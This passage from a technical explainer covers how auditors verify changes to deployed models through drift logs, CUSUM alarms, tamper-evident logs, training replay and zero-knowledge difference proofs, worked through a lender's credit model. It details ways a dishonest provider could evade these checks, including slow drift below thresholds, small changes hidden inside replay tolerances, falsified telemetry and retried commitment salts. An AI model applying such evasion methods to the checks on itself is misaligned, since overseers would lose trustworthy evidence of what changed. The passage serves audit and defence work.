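| Slow | 0.005 | 29 | 16.9 updates |
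| Fast | 0.05 | 128 | 3.9 updates |

The fast model had ten times the slow model's learning rate and more noise, but sent only 4.4 times as many packets. So the number of packets rises with the model's activity, but not in proportion to the learning rate.

The rule saves storage and transmission, but the lender still has to run the whole reference set after every update. The rule could also help the lender decide which states to keep. If the lender saved the 14 GB of weights only when it sent a packet, a model with 29 packets in 500 updates would need about 400 GB, instead of the 7 TB needed to save the weights after every update.

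A disadvantage is that the auditor cannot tell from a lack of packets whether the model changed. If none arrives for a month, the model may have stayed the same, the software may have crashed, the network may have lost the packets, or the lender may have switched reporting off. Nagaraj suggests that the auditor learn the normal rate of packets and treat an unusually long gap as a warning. This works only if the model normally changes at a fairly steady rate.

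The lender's software could instead send a numbered message every day with the current hash, whether or not the model had changed. A crash or lost message would leave a visible gap, and the lender would have at most a day to rewrite states it had not yet reported. A dishonest lender could still update the model and keep sending the old hash.

### An alarm for sustained change

The packet's alarm statistic comes from the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, a standard method for detecting a lasting shift in a series of measurements. It starts at zero and changes with each update:

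Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + δₜ − κ)

The reference value κ is the change expected in normal operation. If κ is 5 and four updates change the outputs by 4, 8, 9 and 3, the statistic goes to 0, 3, 7 and 5. One slightly large update has little effect, but a run of them pushes the total up to the alarm level. Nagaraj proposes two alarm levels. At the lower one, the new version would be tested alongside the live system for 24 hours, and at the higher one a person would have to approve it.

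In his test, Nagaraj set κ at about 0.000048, a level that 95% of honest updates stayed below, and the alarm at 0.005. The alarm never went off in 150 honest runs of 5,000 updates each. He then added a hidden movement of the weights from update 50 onwards. The alarm went off 7 updates after the movement began when its size was 0.02 per update, 1 update after at 0.05, and immediately at 0.10.

All three movements were large by the test's own standard. Even the smallest reached 0.005 in about seven updates, so it must have changed the outputs by more than ten times κ with each update. The test therefore doesn't show how the alarm would respond to a lender that changed its model slowly.

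In theory, CUSUM also has the shortest worst-case delay in detecting a shift, in the long run, for a given rate of false alarms. This holds only if the test uses the relative likelihood of each measurement before and after the shift, which an auditor would rarely know. Nagaraj uses the raw divergence instead and claims only that his version is close to the best possible.

### Small steps in the same direction

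The cumulative drift field adds up the divergence of each update from the one before. The total can greatly understate how far the model has moved from its validated state, because for small changes the divergence grows with the square of the distance. Moving an applicant's estimate from 60% to 55% gives a divergence of about 0.005, and moving it twice as far, to 50%, gives about 0.020, or four times as much.

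Suppose the lender makes 1,000 equal updates, each with a divergence of 10⁻⁸, and all of them push the model in the same direction. The log adds the divergences:

1,000 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁵

But the model has moved 1,000 times as far as in a single update, so its divergence from the January version is about

1,000² × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻²

The logged figure is too small by a factor of 1,000. With the settings from Nagaraj's tests, the lender would never send a packet, because the sum is only 1/500 of the threshold. The alarm would also stay at zero, because each update is far below κ. Yet the model would have diverged from its January state by twice the level that triggers a packet or the alarm.

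The sum can also overstate how far the model has moved. If the lender made 500 of these updates in one direction and then reversed them all, the log would again show 10⁻⁵, but the model would be back where it started. Nagaraj acknowledges that his sum measures activity, not distance from the validated model.

Another version of his threshold rule compares the current outputs directly with those at the last packet. In the example, it would send a packet after about 700 updates. After each packet, it measures from the new state. If the model kept changing in the same direction, five packets would record divergences of 0.005 each, or 0.025 in total, while the divergence from January would be about 0.125.

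The remedy is to compare every version directly with the validated one:

Dₜ = Σᵢ Σᵧ p₀(y | xᵢ) ln [ p₀(y | xᵢ) / pₜ(y | xᵢ) ]

Nagaraj uses this measure for his secret test set, though not for the drift field in the packet. Adding it there would take almost no extra computation or storage, because the lender stores the January outputs once and its software already calculates the current outputs after each update. A packet that included Dₜ would show the full 10⁻² in the example, and a threshold on Dₜ would catch slow movement once it had measurably changed the outputs.

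The sum is still worth keeping. If the lender ran a very different version for one week in June and then restored the old one, Dₜ would be back at zero in July, but the sum would have risen. With both figures, an auditor can distinguish a model that has barely changed from one that changed and was later restored.

### Logging the systems around a model

Nagaraj's packets do not record changes outside the model, such as a new approval threshold. He and Yu designed a log for such changes, intended for AI agents that run computer systems and diagnose faults in them. The "state deltas" in their paper are changes in those systems, such as a payment service going from healthy to degraded, not differences between model weights.

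The log has four types of record, which the lender could use as follows:

| Type | What it records | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Transition | A change from one state to another | The approval threshold goes from 0.15 to 0.25 |
| Observation | A measurement or the result of a check | The refusal rate is 31% this hour |
| Relation | A new, changed or ended connection | The approval service starts using a second model |
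| State checkpoint | Current states, with counts of lost records | All settings at midnight, with no records lost |

Software on each machine numbers its records, groups them into batches, signs each batch and links it to the previous one. A separate collector checks the batches before adding them to the log. At intervals, the collector sends the latest record number and batch hash to a store outside the log. An auditor can then detect whether anyone has removed records from the end of the log, except for records added after the last such message.

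He and Yu report that the new format takes 18.4 bytes per record, 96.4% less than the 512.4 bytes taken by OpenTelemetry JSON, a common text format that repeats every field name in every record. Both figures are for uncompressed data. When both formats are compressed, the new one takes 6.2 bytes and JSON takes 112.8, a reduction of about 94.5%. The new format's 6.2 bytes is also about half the 12.8 bytes reached by the best specialised log compressor in their comparison. The signatures and hashes add only 0.67 bytes per record.

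He and Yu also tampered with stored logs in 500 trials, by flipping bits, removing records, creating gaps between batches and cutting off the end of the log. The checks detected every case, as one would expect if the cryptography works. The trials cover attackers who control the storage or the network. He and Yu assume that the collector and the software that makes the records are both honest, and they exclude stolen keys and events that the application never reports.

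These assumptions suit a company protecting its logs from intruders better than they suit an audit of the company itself. In the lender's case, the auditor or another outsider could run the collector and hold the separate record numbers, but the lender would still run the software that makes the records.

### What an empty search result proves

An auditor will often want to establish that something did not happen, for example that nobody replaced the model in the week of the refusal. In an ordinary log, finding no record of a replacement proves little, because the record may have been lost. He and Yu set out conditions under which an empty result is reliable:

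- Every batch for the period has a valid signature.
- The links between the batches are unbroken.
- No record numbers are missing.
- The definition of the record type is available and matches its hash.
- The latest record number agrees with the one in the separate store.

If all five hold and a search finds nothing, the trusted software recorded no such event in that period. If any fails, the search reports that the log is incomplete or altered instead of returning "nothing found".

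He and Yu tested this with 60 questions about whether a healthy service had suffered faults while a neighbouring one was failing. The system correctly confirmed all 60 times that it had not. The AI agents using conventional logs wrongly blamed the healthy service in 26.7% of cases. In another 30 trials, He and Yu made the network drop records, and the system reported the log as incomplete every time.

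The guarantee applies only to what the log covers. He and Yu require a description of which machines report, which types of event they record, where the known gaps are and how far apart the clocks may be. If the clocks can be two minutes apart, for example, an auditor cannot tell from the log whether an event recorded at one minute to midnight happened on that day or the next.

If the lender's log covers only its main approval server and passes every check for June, the auditor can conclude that this server recorded no change of model. The log would still count as complete if the refusal came from a trial model on a server the lender never connected to it. But she can test the description of coverage by comparing its list of servers with the lender's cloud bills or network records and asking about any missing machines.

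## Can an auditor check that one recorded state led to the next?

An auditor can check the change from one saved state to the next by replay. She loads the earlier state, runs the recorded training step on the recorded data and compares the result with the later state. Suppose the lender's log records that one batch of repayment data moved the debt weight from −0.30 to −0.36. If she reruns the step and gets −0.33, part of the record is false. The lender may have used different data, a higher learning rate or an extra step, but she can't tell which from the mismatch alone.

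Rerunning every training step takes as much computation as the original training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government auditing every AI developer this way would have to spend as much on computing as all of them combined. Most research has therefore looked for ways to learn a lot from replaying a few steps.

### Proof-of-Learning and training transcripts

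*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced a scheme that much of the later work builds on. It was designed partly to settle disputes over who owns a model, since whoever trained the model has the intermediate states, while a thief usually has only the final weights. During training, the owner saves the weights at regular intervals, with a list of the data points used in each step, a hash of those data, and settings such as the learning rate. The owner then encrypts this record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it, ideally with a timestamp.

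The verifier measures how far the weights moved between each saved state and the next, and replays the largest moves from each pass through the data. Honest training tends to move the weights in small steps, so a forger connecting invented states is likely to leave a large jump somewhere. Because hardware introduces small differences, the verifier accepts a replay that ends within a set distance of the recorded weights. That distance has to be calibrated for each combination of model, data and machine.

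The verifier also has to check where training started. If the owner claims to have started from random weights, a statistical test shows whether they look like draws from the stated distribution. If training started from an existing model, the owner has to supply that model's proof too. Without these checks, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were the random starting point.

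Jia and colleagues aimed to make a forged history at least as expensive as real training. That would be enough to deter a thief who wants to avoid the cost of training, but not enough for the lender's auditor, because a lender hiding its use of forbidden data might pay for the extra computing.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted the idea to government rules on large training runs. In Shavit's design, firmware on specialised AI chips occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. The developer keeps a "training transcript" of each run, containing the data, the settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, and the developer must produce a transcript that leads to each snapshot they find.

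This would help show that the records are complete as well as accurate, because a run the developer left out would still have left snapshots on the chips. But the design is high-level and has several unsolved technical problems, and many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. It also covers only training on large numbers of specialised chips. The lender could train its small credit model on an ordinary computer, where no such snapshots would exist.

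### Tying the training history to the data

Later work found that early schemes could accept false transcripts. Choi and colleagues responded by taking away the trainer's freedom to choose the starting weights and the order of the data. Both now follow from a seed calculated from the dataset itself:

s = Hash(Hash(d₁), Hash(d₂), …, Hash(dₐ), r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the data points and r is a random number that the trainer picks. A public random-number generator turns the seed s into the starting weights and the data order. If the lender changed a single repayment figure, the seed would change and produce an unrelated order. A lender that trained on one dataset and claimed another would need the saved states to fit the false dataset, in the order set by that dataset's hash. Choi and colleagues argue that nobody could find such a dataset efficiently, but they don't prove it.

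They also developed a test that needs no retraining. Just after training on a piece of text, a language model predicts it slightly better than comparable text it hasn't seen. If the average loss is 2.9 on unseen text and 2.7 on the training text, the difference of 0.2 measures how far the model has memorised the training text. The difference is usually largest in the first state saved after training on that text, and then fades. A verifier can therefore test whether each saved state shows a fresh increase in this difference for the data that supposedly produced it.

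In experiments on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, this test detected saved states that the researchers had made by averaging other states, a history assembled from two different runs, and cases where a trainer had skipped part of the data. Testing only 1% of the data reduced the compute needed for these checks to about 1.3% of that used for training.

The test cannot find unreported training data, because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. Replaying the affected stretch of training reveals the extra data, even when they make up only 5% of the data in that stretch, but only if the verifier picks that stretch to replay. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few places would escape detection. That could be enough to insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

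The seed also requires the trainer to have the data before training starts. The lender could meet this condition by calculating a new seed from each night's repayments, if each night brought enough data. It could not do so if the model learned from each repayment as it arrived.

### Committing first and choosing the steps afterwards

ReplayAudit, the system by Xia and colleagues for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, combines the tamper-evident records described earlier with replay of randomly chosen steps. The audit has five stages:

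1. Before training, the client and the provider fix the base model, the data and the settings, and publish hashes of them.
2. At every step, the provider records hashes of the state before and after, a hash of the batch, and telemetry. The records form a hash chain. The provider also saves the complete state at intervals, which in the tests was every five steps.
3. After the last step, the provider seals the history by sending the auditor the final hash of the chain, the root of a Merkle tree over all the records, and a hash of the finished weights. The auditor acknowledges the seal.
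4. Only then does anyone draw the random number that selects the steps to check.
5. For each selected step, the provider hands over the last complete state saved before it and the batches used since. The auditor replays the steps up to the selected one and compares every state and telemetry value with the records.

The full design takes the random number from a public beacon, a service that publishes random values at fixed times, so that the selection is unpredictable until after the seal. The auditor uses the first value published after the seal. The provider must also be unable to prepare several seals and submit whichever turns out to be convenient. The working prototype takes its random numbers from the local computer, so an outsider would have to trust that the draw came after the seal.

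Each hash in a record prevents a particular kind of cheating. When Xia and colleagues removed the hash of the agreed settings, a provider could swap the base model without detection. Without the hash of the batch, it could train on data it had never committed to.

Saving a state every five steps is practical here because the system uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each saved state took about 61 MB. If the provider trained all the weights, saving full states this often would take 168 TB over 10,000 steps.

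### How many steps to check

Suppose a training run has N steps, k of them are false, and the auditor checks s steps chosen at random. Write C(n, s) for the number of ways to choose s items from n. There are C(N, s) possible selections, and C(N − k, s) of them miss every false step. Her chance of selecting at least one false step is therefore

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

For a run of 200 steps, this gives:

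| False steps | Chance of selecting one with 10 checks | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 180 |
| 5 | 22.83% | 74 |
| 10 | 40.85% | 41 |
| 20 | 66.02% | 21 |

If only one step is false, the formula reduces to s/N. Checking 10 of 200 steps gives a 5% chance of catching it, and a 90% chance requires checking 180, which is nearly a full rerun.

Sampling is much better at catching misconduct that affects a fixed share of the run than at catching a single false step. If 5% of the steps are false, about 45 checks give a 90% chance of finding one, however long the run is. If only one step is false, the auditor has to check 90% of the run to have the same chance. One false step can be enough to change a model. The provider can alter the weights once and then train honestly from the altered state, and every later step will replay correctly.

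The auditor's chances of finding a false step are somewhat better than the table shows, because she replays every step from the last saved state to the one she selects. If the provider saves the state after steps 5 and 10 and step 6 is false, she will find the fault by selecting any step from 6 to 10. That raises her chance with ten checks from 5% to at least 22.83%. A provider that knows which states are saved would put the false step just before one of them, where few of the steps she could select would lead her to replay it.

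A small chance of detection can deter cheating if the penalty is large. Xia and colleagues calculate that at a 5% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 19 times the gain for cheating to lose money on average. For ten false steps, a penalty of 1.45 times the gain is enough. The calculation assumes that someone can enforce the penalty and that the provider cares only about the average outcome.

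### Using telemetry to choose the steps

An auditor could improve her odds by checking mostly steps that look unusual. ReplayAudit scores each step by how far its change in loss and its update size are from the run's medians. It then takes about 80% of its checks from the top 15% of steps and the rest from the others.

Suppose an auditor checks ten steps in a run of 200, choosing eight from the 30 most unusual steps and two from the 192 not yet selected. If five steps are false and three of them rank in the top 30, the first eight checks miss all three with probability 0.379, and the other two checks then miss with probability 0.948. The auditor therefore selects at least one false step with probability 1 − 0.379 × 0.948, or 64%, compared with 23% if she chose all ten at random. If none of the false steps ranks in the top 30, only the last two checks can select one, and her chance falls to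 5%.

Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model six times for 200 steps each, with five false steps in each run. In three runs, they multiplied the learning rate by four at those steps, and three of the five false steps ranked in the top 30 each time. In the other three runs, they skipped the update at those steps. One skipped step ranked in the top 30 in one run, and none did in the other two.

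The provider can also make the ranking useless, because it writes the telemetry. It can report ordinary values for a false step at no extra risk, since the step would fail a replay anyway. When the researchers replaced the false steps' telemetry with smoothed values, no false step ranked in the top 30. The auditor then needed 92 checks for a 90% chance of selecting a false step, compared with 74 with random selection. Ranking is more useful for finding careless errors than for catching a provider that knows how the auditor chooses steps.

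### What the ReplayAudit tests found

In the main demonstration, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and planted a false loss report at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. A random draw selected ten steps to audit, including 35 and 51. The auditor's software accepted the first seven and stopped at step 35, where the provider had reported an update of size zero but the replay gave 0.085. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. Separate checks of steps 19 and 51 found the other two violations, and a step without a violation passed.

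This shows that the whole procedure works on a model of that size, but a single draw is weak evidence of how often it would succeed. If the auditor had chosen ten of the 100 steps purely at random, she would have selected at least one of the three false ones only 27% of the time.

The researchers measured how long audits take on a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, again over 100 steps. For each type of misconduct, they worked out how many checks would give at least a 90% chance of selecting a false step. They then timed audits with that many checks on an honest run, so that no audit would end early.

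| Misconduct | Random checks | Checks guided by telemetry | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate too high at 5 steps | 37 (265 s) | 12 (135 s) | −49% |
| Learning rate too high at 10 steps | 20 (189 s) | 6 (63 s) | −67% |
| 5 skipped updates | 37 (265 s) | 46 (365 s) | +38% |

The researchers found these numbers of checks by using their knowledge of which steps were false, which no real auditor has. An auditor who chose 12 checks because she expected changes to the learning rate would have only an 11% chance of selecting one of the five skipped updates.

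The times also depend on how the software repeats work. It replays each selected step separately, even when the intervals overlap, and sometimes replays the previous interval too. To check all 100 steps, it replayed 395 steps, counting repeats, in 766 seconds. At the same average speed, a single pass through all 100 steps would take about 194 seconds, less than the 265 seconds for 37 random checks. On a run this short, the auditor would do better to rerun everything once. Sampling becomes worthwhile on longer runs, as long as the misconduct affects a reasonable share of the steps.

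In runs on models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 training steps, and every result matched the original bit for bit. Exact replay requires the provider to use slower, deterministic versions of the main computations. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the whole system made training 13.4% slower with text sequences of 512 tokens (word fragments) and 49.9% slower with sequences of 2,048. Nearly all of the slowdown came from deterministic computation, and hashing and saving the states added less than one percentage point. The slowdown affects every run, whether or not anyone audits it.

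### Replay without showing the auditor the weights

ReplayAudit requires the provider to show the auditor its saved states and data. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for providers that refuse to do this. The replay runs inside a trusted execution environment on the provider's premises, and the client receives only the result. The researchers chose this approach because they consider zero-knowledge proofs too slow for large models.

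AFTUNE's trusted environment had 16 GB of memory, far less than the state of a large model in training needs, so AFTUNE divides the computation into blocks. Each block covers a few neighbouring layers of the model over a few training steps, typically four layers and eight steps.

The provider stores everything that enters or leaves each block. Between layers, this means the activations (the intermediate results that one layer passes forward to the next) and the gradients that pass back during training. Between groups of steps, it means the weights and the optimizer's values. The provider keeps these boundary states and sends the client their hashes.

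To check a block, the trusted environment loads its boundary states and confirms that they match the hashes. It then recomputes the block from its inputs and compares the results with the recorded outputs. The hashes establish only that the states have not changed since they were hashed. Their accuracy is checked through the links between blocks. Each block's output is the next block's input, so if the provider records a false output, the block that should have produced it will fail the check. The chain starts from a hash of the base model, published before the contract, and the client's own data, neither of which the provider can adapt to a particular client.

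The system slowed training by between 11% and 36% on two language models, depending on the size of the blocks. With blocks of four layers and eight steps, the figures for 2,048 training examples were:

| Model and method | Extra training time | Storage | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, simple optimizer | 17% | 206 GB | 78 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, simple optimizer | 21% | 146 GB | 48 s |
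| Llama-3.1-8B, AdamW optimizer | 33% | 207 GB | 83 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 16% | 115 GB | 34 s |

Storage is a serious obstacle. The 2,048 examples cover only 128 training steps, and at the rate in the second row, 10,000 steps would need about 11 TB. LoRA reduces this only a little, because most of its storage goes to activations and gradients. Checking is also slow. With the simple optimizer, the whole run on Llama-3.1-8B took 76 seconds, including recording, while checking one of its more than 100 blocks took 48 seconds. Jin and colleagues point out that several trusted environments can check blocks in parallel without tying up the graphics processors.

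They also calculated how likely a client would be to catch different kinds of misconduct on Llama-3.1-8B with blocks of this size:

| Misconduct | Share of blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping half the training steps | 5% | 99.3% |
| Skipping a quarter of the steps | 5% | 87.3% |
| Replacing 10% of the training data, blocks chosen at random | 20% | 35.9% |
| Replacing 10% of the training data, only input blocks checked | 10% | 97.8% |
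| Replacing every layer at one step | 20% | 87.3% |
| Altering 10% of the weights at one step | 50% | 50.0% |

These figures are calculated from the sampling formula, not measured in trials, and assume that the provider confines its cheating to as few blocks as possible. As in the table for 200 steps, a provider that skips much of the training to cut costs is easy to catch, but a single targeted change is hard to detect. The third and fourth rows are the most useful for the lender. An auditor who suspects substituted repayment data can limit her checks to the blocks where data enter the model, so she needs far fewer of them. She has to keep this plan secret until the lender has submitted all its hashes.

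### Exact matches and tolerances

AFTUNE accepts a block if the difference between the recomputed and recorded values is small relative to the recorded values. Xia and colleagues accept only an exact match.

AFTUNE can't require an exact match because the provider trains on graphics processors and the trusted environment runs on an ordinary processor. When Xia and colleagues multiplied the same matrices on both kinds of hardware, between 0.04% and 0.2% of the entries in the results differed. An exact comparison would therefore reject honest providers. A tolerance also lets the provider keep its usual software instead of switching to deterministic versions, unless it chooses to save the weights less often to reduce storage. It then has to recompute the missing states when the client asks for them, and those states must match their hashes exactly.

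A tolerance lets a provider make small changes without failing the check. Suppose the lender's auditor accepts a difference of up to 0.001 in any weight, and the lender lowers the debt weight by an extra 0.001 every night. Each replay starts from the previous night's recorded weights, which already include the earlier changes, so each replay passes. If the ordinary updates cancel out, the debt weight goes from −0.30 to −0.36 in 60 nights. The applicant who scored 0.20 in January now scores 0.08, and the lender refuses her the loan. The auditor could catch this by replaying all 60 nights in a single run, but rounding differences also build up over a longer replay, so the auditor would need a larger tolerance.

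Jin and colleagues tested whether a provider could hide an attack within their tolerance. To plant a backdoor or force a wrong answer by altering the weights, they needed changes many times larger than the rounding differences in a block. This suggests that the check would catch such a change if it were made all at once, but they did not test one spread over many blocks. When they altered activations while the model was answering a request, some attacks succeeded with changes no larger than the rounding differences of bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. They therefore recommend using at least 32-bit numbers to check individual answers.

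An exact match leaves no such room, and nobody has to decide how much difference is acceptable. But the auditor needs the same type of graphics processor and the same software as the provider, and the provider has to train more slowly. When the provider is under suspicion, as the lender is, exact matching is worth these drawbacks if the auditor can get the hardware.

Better software may remove the need for identical hardware. Open-1B is a language model trained from scratch, and an outsider can repeat its training steps on ordinary hardware, so exact replay isn't limited to short fine-tuning jobs. Xia and colleagues also cite Hawkeye, a 2026 system that exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA's graphics processors on an ordinary processor.

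### When two replayers disagree

Exact results also let a referee settle a dispute without rerunning the whole training. Verde, a 2025 system by Arun and colleagues, combines arithmetic routines that give bit-for-bit identical results with a method called refereed delegation, in which two parties independently carry out the same computation. If their final results agree, the client accepts them. If not, the referee finds the first step at which they differ and reruns only that step.

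Suppose the lender and a contractor working for the regulator both run the same 200 steps and end up with different weights. The referee compares their hashes at step 100. If these match, the first difference came later, so the referee compares the hashes at step 150. Each comparison halves the range, so eight are enough to find the first step where the results differ. The referee then reruns that step to see who was wrong. With inexact arithmetic, two honest parties could differ from the first step on, so finding where they first differ wouldn't show that either was wrong.

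Unlike sampling, this method covers every step and so catches even a single false one, as long as at least one of the two parties is honest. It requires a second complete run by someone with access to all the data, which would be manageable for the lender's small model but very expensive for a large language model.

### Unchecked steps, bad data and other possible histories

A sampling audit can pass even if many steps are false. If an auditor checks ten random steps out of 200 and all match, she can be 90% confident only that fewer than 41 steps were false. She knows even less about what happened before the first recorded state, unless she has evidence of where that state came from.

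Replay also does not test whether the data were suitable. Suppose the lender's January data wrongly record some late payments as defaults, and the lender commits to these data before training. A replay on the same data gives the same weights, so every step passes. Xia and colleagues included harmful data of this kind in their simulations as a control, and the audit detected none of them.

Finally, a match shows only that the recorded data could have produced the new weights. A training step averages the effects of all the examples in a batch. If one repayment record would move the debt weight by −0.04 and another by −0.08, the average is −0.06. Two other records with effects of −0.05 and −0.07 give the same average. Either pair takes the weight from −0.30 to −0.36, so the auditor cannot tell from a successful replay which pair the lender used.

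If the lender has to commit to its data before training, it can no longer look for a convenient substitute afterwards, and the seed designed by Choi and colleagues removes its control over the order of the data. But the lender still picks the random number r in the seed's formula and may try several values. It could train 50 models on the same data with different values of r, keep the most profitable one and delete the rest, and the history of the model it kept would pass every replay.

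## Can a change be proved to stay within limits without revealing the weights?

To replay a training step, either the auditor or a trusted chip on the provider's premises has to load the weights and the data. A lender that refuses both options can still offer a zero-knowledge proof that the difference between its committed January and June models stays within a limit.

*Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) calls this a Succinct Model Difference Proof, where "succinct" means that the proof is short and quick to check even when the model is large. In the paper's setting, a trusted party publishes a commitment to a base model, an untrusted party changes the model and commits to the result, and a verifier sets the policy that the difference must satisfy. For the lender, the base is the model validated in January. The auditor needs to have received the commitment to that model in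 January, and she has to set the policy herself, because the lender could choose a limit that permits anything.

The policies apply separately to each block of weights, usually one matrix. There are three:

| Policy | What it limits | Value for the lender's update (0, −0.06, 0, +0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded size | The square root of the sum of the squared changes | 0.063 |
| Few changed entries | The number of weights that differ | 2 |
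| Low rank | The number of independent patterns in the change | 1 |

Shang and Chen released the first version of the paper in April 2026. The revised version adds a third author and new experiments, and it defines the size policy differently. The first version's header named the 2026 ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, but the revised version omits that header, so it is safest to treat the work as a preprint.

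### Counting the changed weights

Suppose the auditor allows the lender to change one weight, but the lender changes two and admits only to changing the debt weight. The lender commits to the change it claims, (0, −0.06, 0, 0), and proves that this has at most one nonzero entry. After this step, and not before, the software draws a random number for each weight, say 3, 5, 2 and 7. It multiplies each change by its random number and adds the results. The proof fails because the true difference between the two committed models gives 5 × (−0.06) + 7 × 0.02 = −0.16, while the claimed change gives −0.30.

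The lender could escape detection only if the hidden change happened to cancel out. The real protocol draws its random numbers from a range of about 2²⁵⁶ values, so this practically never happens. In 500 trials, Shang and colleagues changed 500 weights under a policy that allowed 100, and the test rejected the change every time.

This policy suits methods that alter very little of a model, such as prefix tuning, which trains a few vectors placed before the input. It suits ordinary training badly because the proofs take about 150 bytes per permitted change. For the update of 42 million weights described earlier, a proof would be 6.3 GB, 25 times the size of the delta.

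### Low-rank changes and LoRA

A matrix has rank 1 if all its rows are multiples of a single row, and rank 4 if it is a sum of four such matrices but no fewer. LoRA fine-tuning makes low-rank changes to a model's weights. For a 4096 by 4096 block of weights at rank 4, it trains a 4096 by 4 matrix and a 4 by 4096 matrix, whose product is the change. These two matrices contain 32,768 numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in the block.

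To prove that a change has low rank, the lender turns it into a polynomial. Suppose a block of two rows changes by 2 and 4 in the first row and by 3 and 6 in the second. With these changes as coefficients, the polynomial is

2 + 4Y + 3X + 6XY = (2 + 3X)(1 + 2Y)

The polynomial splits into two factors because the change has rank 1. The lender commits to the factors before anyone draws a random point. At X = 5 and Y = 7, for example, the polynomial equals 2 + 28 + 15 + 210 = 255, and the product of the factors is 17 × 15 = 255. If the last weight had changed by 7 instead of 6, the polynomial would equal 290. No other factors would match that polynomial at every point, so a lender that has to commit before the draw can't choose factors that are sure to match. For a rank of 8, the lender commits to eight pairs of factors and adds up their products. With blocks of up to 4096 by 4096, the chance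 of a false match is below 2⁻²⁴³.

Shang and colleagues checked a rank-16 change against a rank-8 policy, and the test rejected it in all 500 trials. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 with LoRA at rank 8. All 48 of its attention matrices passed a rank-8 policy and failed a rank-4 one.

The test is exact, which causes a problem when a provider merges a LoRA change into the model and rounds the result. For example, a change with rows (0.12, 0.24) and (0.06, 0.12) has rank 1. Rounded to one decimal place, the rows become (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.1), which have rank 2. In a large block, rounding errors usually raise the rank to nearly its maximum, so an honest lender that stored its merged weights in 16 bits could fail. It would have to store them precisely enough to represent the product exactly, or leave the added matrices in a separate file. With a separate file, it would hardly need the proof, because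 the hash of the base model would be unchanged and the dimensions of the added matrices would limit the rank.

The protocol also reveals slightly more than it should. The lender discloses the values of its polynomials at the random point, so someone who had guessed the June weights could check the guess by evaluating it at the same point. The lender could prevent this by proving the equation without disclosing the values.

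### A size limit that lets large changes through

For the size policy, the software gives every weight a random plus or minus sign and adds up the changes with those signs. It repeats this m times with new signs. The lender proves that it calculated each sum from the two committed models and that none of them, ignoring its sign, is above the threshold

τ = ε √(2 ln(2m/δ))

where ε is the permitted size and δ is the intended probability of error. With the lender's changes of −0.06 and +0.02, each sum is either 0.08 or 0.04 in size. The root mean square of those two values is 0.063, the size of the update, so the sums do carry the right information.

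The threshold makes poor use of it. Shang and colleagues used 40 sums and a δ of 0.005, which puts the threshold at 4.40ε. It has to be well above ε, because an honest lender whose change is exactly ε must pass all 40 comparisons. But then a lender that exceeds the limit will often pass too. When a change is spread over many weights, the sums follow a normal distribution, and the chance of passing is:

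| True size of the change | 40 sums, δ = 0.005 | 100 sums, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2ε | 99% | 98% |
| 1.5ε | 87% | 74% |
| 2ε | 32% | 7% |
| 3ε | 0.2% | under 0.001% |

A change to a single weight is even harder to catch. Every sum then has exactly the size of that change, so a change of up to 4.40ε passes every time. If the auditor allowed the lender a change of 0.05, the threshold would be 0.22. The lender could move the debt weight from −0.30 to −0.50, four times the permitted change, and be certain to pass. The applicant who scored 0.20 in January would then score −0.20.

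These results contradict the paper's main theorem about the size test. According to the theorem, with 40 sums, any change larger than 1.35ε has at most about a 0.5% chance of passing, but a spread-out change just over that size passes about 96% of the time. The proof is wrong because it takes a standard inequality that limits how often a sum is large and applies it as if it limited how often a sum is small.

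The reported experiment doesn't fit the protocol either. Shang and colleagues report that the test rejected 498 of 500 spread-out changes of 1.5ε, but the formula predicts about 63 rejections. A stricter threshold in the software wouldn't explain the difference. A threshold that rejected 498 would be about 2.3ε and would also reject about 16% of honest changes of 0.8ε, the size used in the paper's speed tests, but the paper reports no false rejections in 500 honest trials.

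A better test would limit the average square of the same sums. This average is an unbiased estimate of the squared size of the change, whether the change is concentrated or spread out. With 100 sums, the limit could be set so that an honest change of exactly ε fails at most about 0.5% of the time, and a spread-out change of 1.5ε would then fail more than 99% of the time. The lender would have to prove one statement about the total of the squares instead of 100 statements about separate sums.

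The number of sums also needs a different rule. The paper sets it at 4 ln(1/δ)/ε², which depends on the weights' units. For the limit used on GPT-2, ε = 3.0, the formula gives three sums, although the test used 40. For ε = 0.05, it gives about 8,500.

Whichever statistic the test uses, the random signs must be chosen after the lender commits to the weights. The prototype calculates them from a hash of the proof's messages, which include the commitments. If the lender made a change twice the permitted size and failed the test, it could commit to the same weights again with a new salt, get new signs and try again. With a pass rate of 32%, it would need about three attempts. The lender can't do this if the auditor already holds the June commitment, for instance in a tamper-evident log, or if she supplies the randomness herself.

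The first version of the paper would also have rejected honest providers. It stated the limit in the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch an input, while the sums depend on the squared changes of all the weights. Suppose a lender adds ε to each of the 4,096 weights on the diagonal of a block. The spectral norm of this change is ε, which the policy allowed. But the sums have a typical size of √4096 × ε, or 64ε, and the threshold with 100 sums was 4.45ε, so the lender would have had almost no chance of passing. The revised version fixes this by measuring the change with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the summed squares.

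### Measured and estimated costs

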